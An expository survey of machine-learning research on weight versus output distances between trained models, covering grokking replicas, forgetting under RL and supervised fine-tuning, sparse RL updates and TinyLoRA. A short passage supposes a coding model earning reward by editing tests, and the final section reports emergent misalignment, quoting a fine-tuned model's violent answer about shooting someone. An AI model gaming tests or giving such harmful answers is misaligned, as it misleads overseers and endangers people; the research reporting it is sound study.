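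Two runs can hold nearly the same information for the output layer even when no reordering of their hidden units would bring their weights close together. The result therefore doesn't mean that a rotation would make the weights equal. The networks square each hidden value separately, so rotating the squared values is generally not the same as changing the incoming weights. Reordering the hidden units is a symmetry of such a network, but an arbitrary rotation isn't.

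### A comparison of 64 runs

Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, set out to measure both kinds of distance between runs, before and after grokking. They trained 64 transformers, each with about 227,000 weights, on addition modulo 113, with 16 random initializations in each of four set-ups. Three set-ups used 25%, 30% and 40% of the pairs for training, and the fourth used random labels as a control.

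Within 40,000 epochs, the first three set-ups grokked in 0, 11 and 16 of their 16 runs. Each set-up used a different random choice of training pairs, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference. Only the 16 runs trained on 40% of the pairs had as many checkpoints as the study required, which left 120 pairs of networks to compare.

After memorization, the networks had all learned the same training pairs but computed almost unrelated functions on the rest of the table. Two networks gave the same answer on an average of 2.3% of the 7,661 held-out pairs, a little above the 0.9% expected from independent guessing. After grokking, all the networks agreed on every held-out pair.

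The later figure follows from accuracy, since all 16 networks got every held-out pair right and so had to agree on them. Opus and Lu expected this before the runs finished, because two networks that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of inputs. They therefore made weights their main measure.

Perfect agreement means more here than it would for images or text, because the table contains every possible input. Since the 16 networks also answer the training pairs correctly, they are all the same classifier. They may still differ in confidence or in how they compute the answer. In one group of eight, averaging the networks' probabilities lowered the loss by only 0.1% compared with a single network, which suggests that their confidence differs little. But Opus and Lu stored only average losses, so they could not check how much individual networks varied.

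The study compared weights by their overlap, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, it first reordered one network's units to match the other's. In a test on one pair of runs, reordering raised the overlap from −0.001, an angle of almost exactly 90°, to 0.182, or about 80°. At 90°, two vectors of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart.

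However, the code reordered the hidden units incorrectly. A unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias (a constant added to its value) have to move together, but the code moved the weights and left the biases in place. It also ignored symmetries inside the attention heads. The reordered network therefore no longer computed the same function as the original, and the overlap compared one trained network with a scrambled version of another.

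The standard deviation of the overlaps grew across the transition, from 0.0044 to 0.0247. This might have shown that some pairs of solutions are much closer than others if the method had been correct, but the faulty alignment may have worked better for some checkpoints than for others. Opus and Lu also never compared the random-label networks at matching epochs, so continued training and weight decay could have widened the spread without any grokking. They recorded the outcome as undetermined.

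A second safeguard failed for an unrelated reason. The plan required overlaps computed at ordinary and double precision to agree to within one part in a million. All 120 pairs failed because rounding errors in a sum over 227,000 weights are typically about 57 times larger than that.

Opus and Lu had tested the alignment before relying on it. They scrambled a network's units, used the code to undo the scrambling and got an overlap of exactly 1. But the same faulty routine did both the scrambling and the restoring, so the errors canceled. Measuring a function distance would have exposed the problem, because the reordered network's outputs would have changed on even a few pairs.

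## Forgetting after fine-tuning, predicted from outputs and from weights

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so the hidden units of the two models normally stay in the same order. Researchers can therefore measure the weight distance between the models without the alignment step that went wrong in Opus and Lu's comparison. This makes fine-tuning a good test of whether distance in weights or in outputs better predicts a change in behavior. The most studied change is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at things it could already do as it learns something new.

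The two main ways to fine-tune a language model differ in where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers from elsewhere, such as a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reported that models trained with RL forget less than models trained with SFT, even when both learn the new task equally well. They proposed that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on prompts from the new task.

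The KL divergence between the two models depends on their order. The forward KL, which the proposed law uses, averages over the old model's answers, while the reverse KL averages over the new model's answers.

### Three language tasks and a robot task

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on math problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. For RL, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and favors those that earn more reward than the rest of the group. They gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, without penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. For SFT, they used correct math solutions from DeepSeek R1 and correct chemistry answers from GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding.

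In the robot task, a 7-billion-weight model that controls a simulated arm learned to pick up a can. Forgetting meant getting worse at opening and closing drawers.

The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method reached. Comparing single runs would have been unfair, because a higher learning rate can improve the new skill but also increase forgetting. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in math, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

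RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain this. The model learns from its own current answers, and it also learns from wrong answers, which training makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task by adding two methods, one that uses only the model's own right answers and another that uses right and wrong answers from other sources. The first behaved like RL and the second like SFT. Learning from its own answers therefore kept the model close to its starting point.

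### Nine predictors on a digit task

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared possible predictors of forgetting on a small three-layer network. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and is correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. Many different output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, just as many different texts can answer a question correctly.

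The network first learned this task together with a second one, classifying pictures of clothing, from 500 images of each kind. In this stage, each digit's label was picked at random from those with the right parity. The network was then fine-tuned on parity alone, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose randomly between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any label with the right parity.

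The researchers produced about 500 checkpoints with each method by varying the learning rate, schedule and training length. They fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate predictor. The table gives R², the share of the variance in forgetting that each curve explains. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

| Predictor | What it measures | R² |
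|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Outputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | Outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation | Outputs | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 | Weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm | Weights | 0.58 |
| L2 distance | Outputs | 0.56 |
| L2 distance | Hidden activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance | Hidden activations | 0.52 |
| L1 distance | Weights | 0.34 |

When forgetting is plotted against forward KL, the checkpoints from RL and SFT fall on a single curve. This includes both versions of SFT, although they traded off learning and forgetting differently. The weight measures failed to predict forgetting, since some networks moved far without forgetting and others forgot after a small move. The comparison did not include plain Euclidean distance. It also gives no R² for the share of weights that changed, and that share depended on the precision of the stored numbers.

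The Fisher-weighted measure's low R² suggests that many of the weight changes were too large for a local approximation. For small changes, the measure approximates the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, where the forgetting happens, so the measure might have predicted forgetting better if the changes had been smaller.

The L2 distance between outputs predicted forgetting no better than the best weight measures did, so the choice of function distance matters too. One reason may be that the L2 distance levels off early. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the five correct labels a probability of 20%, and SFT pushes it toward always answering 0. As the other four labels fall from 1% each to 0.01% each, the L2 distance from the starting outputs rises only from 0.85 to 0.89, while the forward KL rises from 2.1 to 5.8 nats. But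 total variation also levels off, and it predicted forgetting much better than L2 did, so leveling off can't be the whole explanation.

The R² values are less precise than they look, because the 500 checkpoints for each method came from at most 60 combinations of settings, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. In a more direct test, the researchers changed the KL on purpose. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the starting network's outputs, then used SFT to train a network on labels drawn from it. This network forgot even less than the RL networks. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. In this task, at least, the answers used for training mattered more than the algorithm.

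In the language models, forward KL explained less of the forgetting, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates. They point out that the fit's errors average zero, but this is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it doesn't rule out other causes.

### Why a model's own answers lead to nearby solutions

Suppose a question has several right answers, and the old model gives one of them with total probability P. A new model that is always right must put all its probability on these answers. Its reverse KL from the old model is then

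KL(new ‖ old) = KL(new ‖ old, right answers only) − ln P,

where "right answers only" means the old model's distribution after removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. The last term is the same for every model that is always right. The other is zero only if the new model keeps the right answers in their old proportions. So the closest perfect solution is the distribution one gets by sampling from the old model and discarding every wrong answer. RL does something similar in small steps, by sampling from the current model and strengthening the answers that earned a reward.

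For example, if the old model is right 20% of the time, the smallest KL that makes it always right is −ln 0.2 = ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. If SFT instead trains it to always give one particular right answer that it used to give 1% of the time, the KL is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Being always right requires 1.6 of those nats, and the other 3.0 come from no longer giving the other right answers.

The forward KL behaves differently as the new model becomes nearly perfect. In the table, all answers that training does not reinforce keep their old proportions to each other.

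| New model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time, right answers in old proportions | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Always right, right answers in old proportions | 1.6 | infinite |
| Gives the one fixed answer 99% of the time | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Always gives the one fixed answer | 4.6 | infinite |

The forward KL becomes infinite when the new model gives zero probability to an answer the old model sometimes gave. Real models never quite reach zero, but their forward KL depends heavily on how thoroughly training removes the old answers. For a given accuracy, both the forward and reverse KL are lower when the correct answers keep their relative proportions from the old model. This helps connect Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem about the reverse KL with their forgetting law, which uses the forward KL.

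The theorem states that policy-gradient RL, which includes GRPO, converges to the always-right model with the least reverse KL from the starting model. It assumes a finite set of possible answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a model from an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Each update must fit the reweighted answers exactly, or with errors whose total over training is finite. The proof also assumes that the model gives every answer a positive probability and that it can be right every time. Taken literally, these two conditions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the result can only describe a limit that the model approaches.

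Neural networks are generally not exponential families, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this may prevent exact convergence. Ordinary gradient steps also don't fit the reweighted answers exactly. For example, suppose a model stores one score per answer, converts the scores to probabilities, and starts with 15% on one right answer and 5% on another. On average, a policy-gradient step raises the first score three times as fast as the second, so the ratio between the two probabilities grows beyond the 3 to 1 that the least-KL solution would keep. The theorem therefore explains a tendency of RL but doesn't determine where a given run will end.

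Even the closest solution can be far from the old model. If the old model is right once in a million attempts, the least KL is 13.8 nats. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated model made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that has to move to a new task. At the same level of success on the new task, the SFT objective reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the RL objective left it mostly intact. When the new task was further away, RL began to forget too. With only one bell curve for both, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar two-part model, if the SFT data contain only the new task, the optimum gives the old part no weight, even though the model could represent it perfectly.

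A small KL also offers limited protection against loopholes. Suppose a coding model earns its reward 20% of the time, and one in twenty of those successes comes from editing the tests. The closest model in KL that always earns the reward edits the tests 5% of the time, up from 1%.

### A bound on how much scores can change

KL does give a guarantee about scores, but only on the inputs where someone measures it. For one prompt, the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the total variation between the two models. The limit that Pinsker's inequality sets on the probability of any behavior therefore applies to scores too. Averaged over prompts,

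change in score ≤ average of √(KL/2).

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use the reverse KL to prove a version of the bound that is twice as loose, √(2·KL). For the model that went from 20% right to always right with a KL of 1.6 nats, the tighter bound allows a change of 90 percentage points, and the actual change is 80. At 2 nats or more, the tighter bound allows any change.

The bound limits forgetting on a coding test only if the KL is measured on that test's prompts, over complete answers. A model could therefore answer chemistry questions almost as before and still lose its ability to code. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL on the new task because a model's old tasks are too numerous to list. Their law is thus an observed regularity and doesn't follow from the bound.

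The bound also doesn't imply that a large KL on a test means a large change in score. A model that rewords all its answers can have a large KL and keep the same score.

### Later tests of the forgetting law

Khan and colleagues found that forgetting rose steadily with KL across several training methods. Their own method, TMS, trains a fresh copy of the old model mostly on answers saved from ten checkpoints of an earlier SFT run. In a model with 3 billion weights, ordinary SFT lowered the score on a science benchmark from 80.5 to 42.7, while TMS left it at 79.2 and RL at 80.2. TMS and RL also had small KLs. The paper describes the prompts used to measure these KLs as new-task prompts in one place and evaluation prompts in another, so it is unclear whether the result tests the forgetting law or illustrates the bound.

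Chen and colleagues tested the law on two small language models, each trained on three tasks with three methods. The methods were RL, SFT on answers from a larger model, and SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written before training. RL had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But over all 18 results, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. The table shows the results for models trained on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

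| Model | Training | Forward KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT, old model's answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RL | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT, old model's answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | RL | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The kind of SFT with the larger KL caused less forgetting than the other kind in four of the six combinations, including both in the table. KL also isn't comparable across models, since the Llama model lost almost nothing at 4.1 nats and the Qwen model lost 14 points at 3.0.

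SFT on the old model's correct answers ended with a KL 7 to 26 times that of RL and caused a lot of forgetting. This happened even though, by the argument above, those answers come from the distribution closest to the old model among those that are always right. It was probably because Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per question, so the model could learn those particular texts instead of the distribution behind them. Sampling new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

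*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law on models that learn new facts from documents. One dataset contains 5,000 invented news stories that contradict facts the models had already learned, and the other contains biomedical texts. The paper measured the KL on the training documents and correlated it with forgetting in two skills.

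| Model | Documents | Correlation, instruction following | Correlation, math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The correlations are moderate at best for the news stories and mostly negative for the biomedical texts. But each is based on only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight does. The comparison also included no RL, so it lacked the contrast that is clearest in the other studies. The results are weak evidence against the law, but they do show that the high R² from the digit task can't be assumed for other tasks.

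Padmanabhan and colleagues also added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, which prevented most of the drop in math score in a small Qwen model but little of it in a larger one. After training on the news stories, the 3-billion-weight model's score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty and to 36.2 with it. The 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it.

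In the same experiments, the skills that declined most were those the models had gained late, in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For three of the four models, the correlation between a skill's gain in that stage and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98, though this is somewhat inflated because both quantities include the score just before fine-tuning. Still, a single KL value for the whole model can't capture these differences between skills.

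In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model on science questions with SFT, then continued training it with RL. The RL model retained more of its old skills than the SFT model, although it had a larger KL from the original model. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model had relied on for the science questions, against 52% for the SFT model. They measured the KL on the old tasks, so the result doesn't test the law directly. It is also consistent with the bound, which allows a large KL with no loss of skill. But it does show that a function distance, even when measured on the old tasks, can be wrong about which of two models forgot more.

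### Supervised fine-tuning that forgets little

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that SFT has to cause more forgetting than methods based on a model's own answers. They reran earlier experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches (the number of examples per training step). On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight model trained with these gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on the old ones. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points is about one example per run.

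Joshi and colleagues also retested the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting under SFT, in which an 8-billion-weight Llama model lost 38.5 points on other tasks while learning MMLU. With different settings, SFT matched RL's accuracy on MMLU with essentially no loss on other tasks. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that smaller batches help at low learning rates because they allow more steps in each pass.

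This weakens the explanation that SFT forgets because its training answers come from outside the model, but it is compatible with the forgetting law. Gentler training may change the outputs less, and under the law, methods that reach the same KL forget the same amount. Shenfeld and colleagues used learning rates of at least 0.00001 for SFT on language models, so their comparison may have missed settings at which SFT would have forgotten less.

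## Reinforcement learning that changes few weights

Before the forgetting law, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggested more simply that RL might preserve old skills better than SFT does because it changes fewer weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, they compared public checkpoints from before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

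The comparison covered ten models and seven algorithms, including GRPO and DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the largest model, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. The changed weights were scattered across almost all layers.

Although the changes were sparse, their rank was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. This is not very surprising, because changing a scattered fifth of a matrix's entries almost always gives full rank, even when most of the change lies along a few directions. *Stable rank* is more informative here because it gives little weight to directions with little change. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports it for a model that learned from a teacher's feedback on the model's own answers. The median stable rank stayed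 between 6 and 7 while the share of unchanged weights fell from 76% to 70%. In SFT from the same starting model, the median stable rank rose from 15 to 28.

### Training only the weights that change

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the original model, freezing every weight that had not changed in the first run. Average scores were slightly higher than with full training, rising from 40.3 to 41.9 with DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 on math problems with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps.

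They describe the resulting models as nearly identical to the fully trained ones, because 94.0% of the weights matched with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. But these figures include the frozen weights, which match by construction. If the PRIME run left 77% of the weights unchanged, as in the released PRIME model, then about 40% of the weights that did train ended up different. All the weights matched under a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but this is weak evidence of similarity unless training had moved many of them by more than that.

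In this experiment, choosing the subset required a finished training run. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose the subset before training, by how strongly each weight affected the probabilities of the model's own answers. In a 1.7-billion-weight model learning math, training only the top 0.1% of weights achieved 85% of the gain from full training, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random subsets of the same size did much worse.

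Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for the cause of the sparsity. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% of weights unchanged, against 69.8% with the penalty). The sparsity seemed to depend on whether the training answers resembled those the model already wrote.

| Training | Answers resemble the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
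| The same, repeated with fresh answers | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO without that SFT stage | No | 7.7% |
| Ordinary SFT | No | 6.8% |

These runs used different models and probably different learning rates, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the answers alone.

### Updates too small to store

Many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates that were too small to store. Language models commonly use a number format called bf16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. The next value after 1.0 is 1.0078, so adding less than about 0.004 to a weight of 1.0 leaves it at 1.0. The gaps are smaller for smaller numbers. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update has to exceed about 0.00006 to change the weight.

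RL updates are usually much smaller than this. With the Adam optimizer, the update to each weight is typically about the size of the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in Miahi and Belilovsky's *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same gap in a 30-billion-weight model. A second copy of that model's weights was stored in float32, a format with about seven significant digits, and only 0.54% of the weights in that copy stayed the same in a step.

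Training software that stores the weights only in bf16 can lose the same small update at every step. If it also keeps a float32 copy, the updates add up there until the bf16 value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that takes about 20 steps in the same direction, or about 400 in random directions.

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL training in float32. The sparsity disappeared, and they report identical performance but give no numbers. So the share of changed weights can rise from a minority to nearly all without visibly affecting what the model can do. Precision can still matter. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a small language model for which keeping a float32 copy made the final loss worse at a high learning rate and better at two lower ones.

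### A consistent pattern in where updates land

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replied that precision can't be the whole explanation. Common RL software accumulates updates in float32, so updates that keep moving a weight in the same direction should eventually change its bf16 value. If most weights still look the same after thousands of steps, the larger, steadier updates must be concentrated in particular weights. On this view, rounding makes an existing bias in where updates occur visible by hiding the small updates everywhere else.

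They first replaced the fixed threshold of 0.00001 with a direct comparison of the stored bf16 values. Under the threshold, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged. With the direct comparison, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. For DeepScaleR, a public model with 1.5 billion weights, the direct comparison gives 53.8% unchanged, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) got 77.4% with the fixed threshold.

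Zhu and colleagues' main evidence is that different runs change many of the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns of the matrices. The stripes appeared early in training and persisted.

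Rounding could account for part of this agreement. A smaller update is enough to change a small weight despite rounding, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues find that small weights change more often than expected by chance. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, but both explanations predict that.

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote two layers of a model without changing its function, by rotating some matrices and, in one layer, also reordering the attention heads. After RL, the positions of the changed weights in those layers matched the original run only at chance level, while the match stayed high in the other layers. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where updates land. But reordering the heads would move the changes to new positions even if both runs learned exactly the same thing. The experiment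 therefore shows that the pattern depends on how the weights represent the function, but not that training learned anything different after the rewrite.

Zhu and colleagues ran a freezing experiment, which doesn't depend on which weight changes survive rounding. They labeled half the weights "principal", choosing those with the largest values in a low-rank approximation of their matrix. They predicted that RL avoids these weights because changing them disturbs the model most. The table shows average scores on four math tests.

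| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The order fits the prediction, but the differences are only a few points. The result also seems to conflict with the Fisher study, in which the most useful weights were those that affected the outputs most. The two may be compatible, since "principal" is only a rough proxy for how much a weight affects the outputs, and Adam takes steps of similar size whether a weight's gradient is large or small.

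### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, by adjusting 13 numbers (26 bytes in bf16).

The method, TinyLoRA, is an extreme version of the LoRA adapter, which freezes a large weight matrix and adds a trained low-rank change to it. TinyLoRA replaces each matrix W with

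W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V come from W and describe its two strongest directions. The Pᵢ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ. Many weight matrices share the same vᵢ, which keeps the total count of trained numbers low.

Adjusting one of these numbers therefore changes nearly every entry of several large matrices. The change to each matrix has rank at most 2, but its length is proportional to the vᵢ and has no upper limit, so using only thirteen numbers restricts the directions in which the weights can move but not how far they can go.

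The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by either about 15 points or about 3, depending on which starting figure is correct. The paper's text gives 76% before training, but a table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion weights. The improvement on harder tests, for which the models were trained on harder problems, is clearer. However, the scores for no training and full training come from an earlier paper, so differences in testing may contribute.

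| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, and 196 gave 87%.

Training 13 numbers with SFT gave only 83% on GSM8K, which is below the starting point if that was really 88.2%. To match RL, SFT had to adjust 100 to 1,000 times as many numbers, though this count doesn't measure how far the weights move. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to SFT trying to reproduce every detail of the answers it is given, including details that don't matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, and all of it is about the task.

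TinyLoRA also works along the strongest directions of each matrix, which RL avoids, according to Zhu and colleagues. In their tests, another adapter that starts from those directions gave no clear gain over standard LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. TinyLoRA's success suggests that RL can find a good solution along these directions too, even if unrestricted training usually follows others.

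Finding a solution may require training more parameters than are needed to represent it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher model with standard LoRA, then trained a TinyLoRA student from it. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' performance in math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. On math, they achieved about 10% more reward than TinyLoRA models trained directly with RL.

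### Few, sparse, low-rank and short changes

An update can therefore be small in at least four senses. The table shows four possible changes to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, each small in only one sense. If the original entries are about 0.02 in size, the matrix starts with a length of about 20.

| Change | Numbers trained | Entries changed | Rank | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few: add 0.1 times a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |
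| Sparse: add 1 to each entry on the diagonal | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |
| Low-rank: add 0.1 to every entry, using one column times one row | 2,000 | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| Short: add or subtract 0.00001 at random from every entry | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Only the last change is short, and only it looks large by all the other measures. None of the columns gives the function distance.

These measures can also change at different rates during a single run. *PRISM* (2026) tracked RL in two families of models. Most of the movement in Euclidean distance occurred in the first 200 to 400 steps, but the share of weights that had moved by more than 1% kept growing, from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5–6% at step 960.

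### Different runs move in different directions

Wu and colleagues likewise found that sparsity falls as training continues. In models with 1 and 4 billion weights trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, the number of changed weights kept growing while accuracy went up and down. The share of unchanged weights therefore partly reflects how long training has run.

They also compared pairs of RL models that started from the same weights. In almost every layer, the two updates were nearly at right angles. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions. Runs that change the same weights therefore don't necessarily reach the same solution.

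Wu and colleagues then tried merging, which combines separately trained models by averaging their weights or using a more elaborate formula. On GSM8K, every standard method they tried on a pair of 7-billion-weight RL models produced a model that scored below the pair's average accuracy. Merging a pair of SFT models, which started out less accurate, gave a score above their average.

When two updates have the same length and are at right angles, their average is about 0.71 times as long as each update. The averaged RL model is then closer to the original weights than either model it came from, but it performs worse than they do on average.

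This is also evidence against the linear reading of the nearby-solutions claim. If the linear approximation at the original weights were accurate over these distances, the averaged model's raw outputs would be the average of the two models' raw outputs. Averaging outputs usually gives results at least about as good as the two models' average performance. The drop suggests the approximation failed for these models, even though their updates were sparse.

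### Elicited abilities or new behavior

The small updates have two competing interpretations. One is that RL mostly elicits abilities the model already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the weights, so only the style has to change, for instance toward longer answers. The other interpretation is that a small update can create behavior the model didn't have before.

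The interpretations imply different function distances. If RL elicits existing abilities, the old model should also solve the newly solved problems occasionally, given enough attempts, and the KL divergence can stay small. For example, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 54.5%, as training the 13 numbers did on AMC 2023, requires an average KL of only about 0.13 nats between the new model and the old one. If RL creates new behavior, the new model should give some answers that the old model practically never gave. Making such answers common takes a large KL on those problems, no matter how little the weights change.

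A direct test would therefore sample the original model many times on the problems that only the trained model usually solves. Measuring the weights can't replace this test, because a small change in the weights can alter the outputs as much as a far larger one, as in Shiromani's measurements of preference training.

The 13-number result also supports elicitation. Its 26 bytes (208 bits) are far too few to hold much new mathematical knowledge, so nearly all of what the model uses must come from its original weights. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would also be consistent with elicitation. But all their tests are in math, and a weight change that takes few bits to describe can still change behavior a lot. For example, a single trained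 number could switch a model between two very different ways of answering.

RL also favors elicitation, at least at first, because it can only reward answers the model actually writes. But the model changes during training, so a series of small steps can lead to answers the original model would almost never have given. Zhu and colleagues argued that each step is small in KL divergence, but that doesn't limit the total. In a run without a KL penalty, they found that the KL divergence from the original model rose steadily.

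Elicitation is therefore the better-supported explanation for quick gains in math, particularly in Qwen models. The evidence here is inconclusive for long runs and other tasks.

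## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior on unrelated questions

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. In one test, the models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down and shooting them after training on insecure code.

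This fine-tuning gives the model behavior that no training example contains, whereas forgetting removes an old skill. The training is meant to produce a large function distance on coding questions, but the distance on other questions is surprising.

### A narrow solution and a general one

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (ICLR 2026) asked whether a model could learn a harmful task without also becoming harmful on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of subtly bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones.

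Mixing in good advice from other domains didn't remove the general harmfulness while preserving the bad medical advice. When one-sixth of the advice was bad, the model still became harmful in general. The rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions fell to zero only when the bad advice was diluted 1 to 12, and that model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

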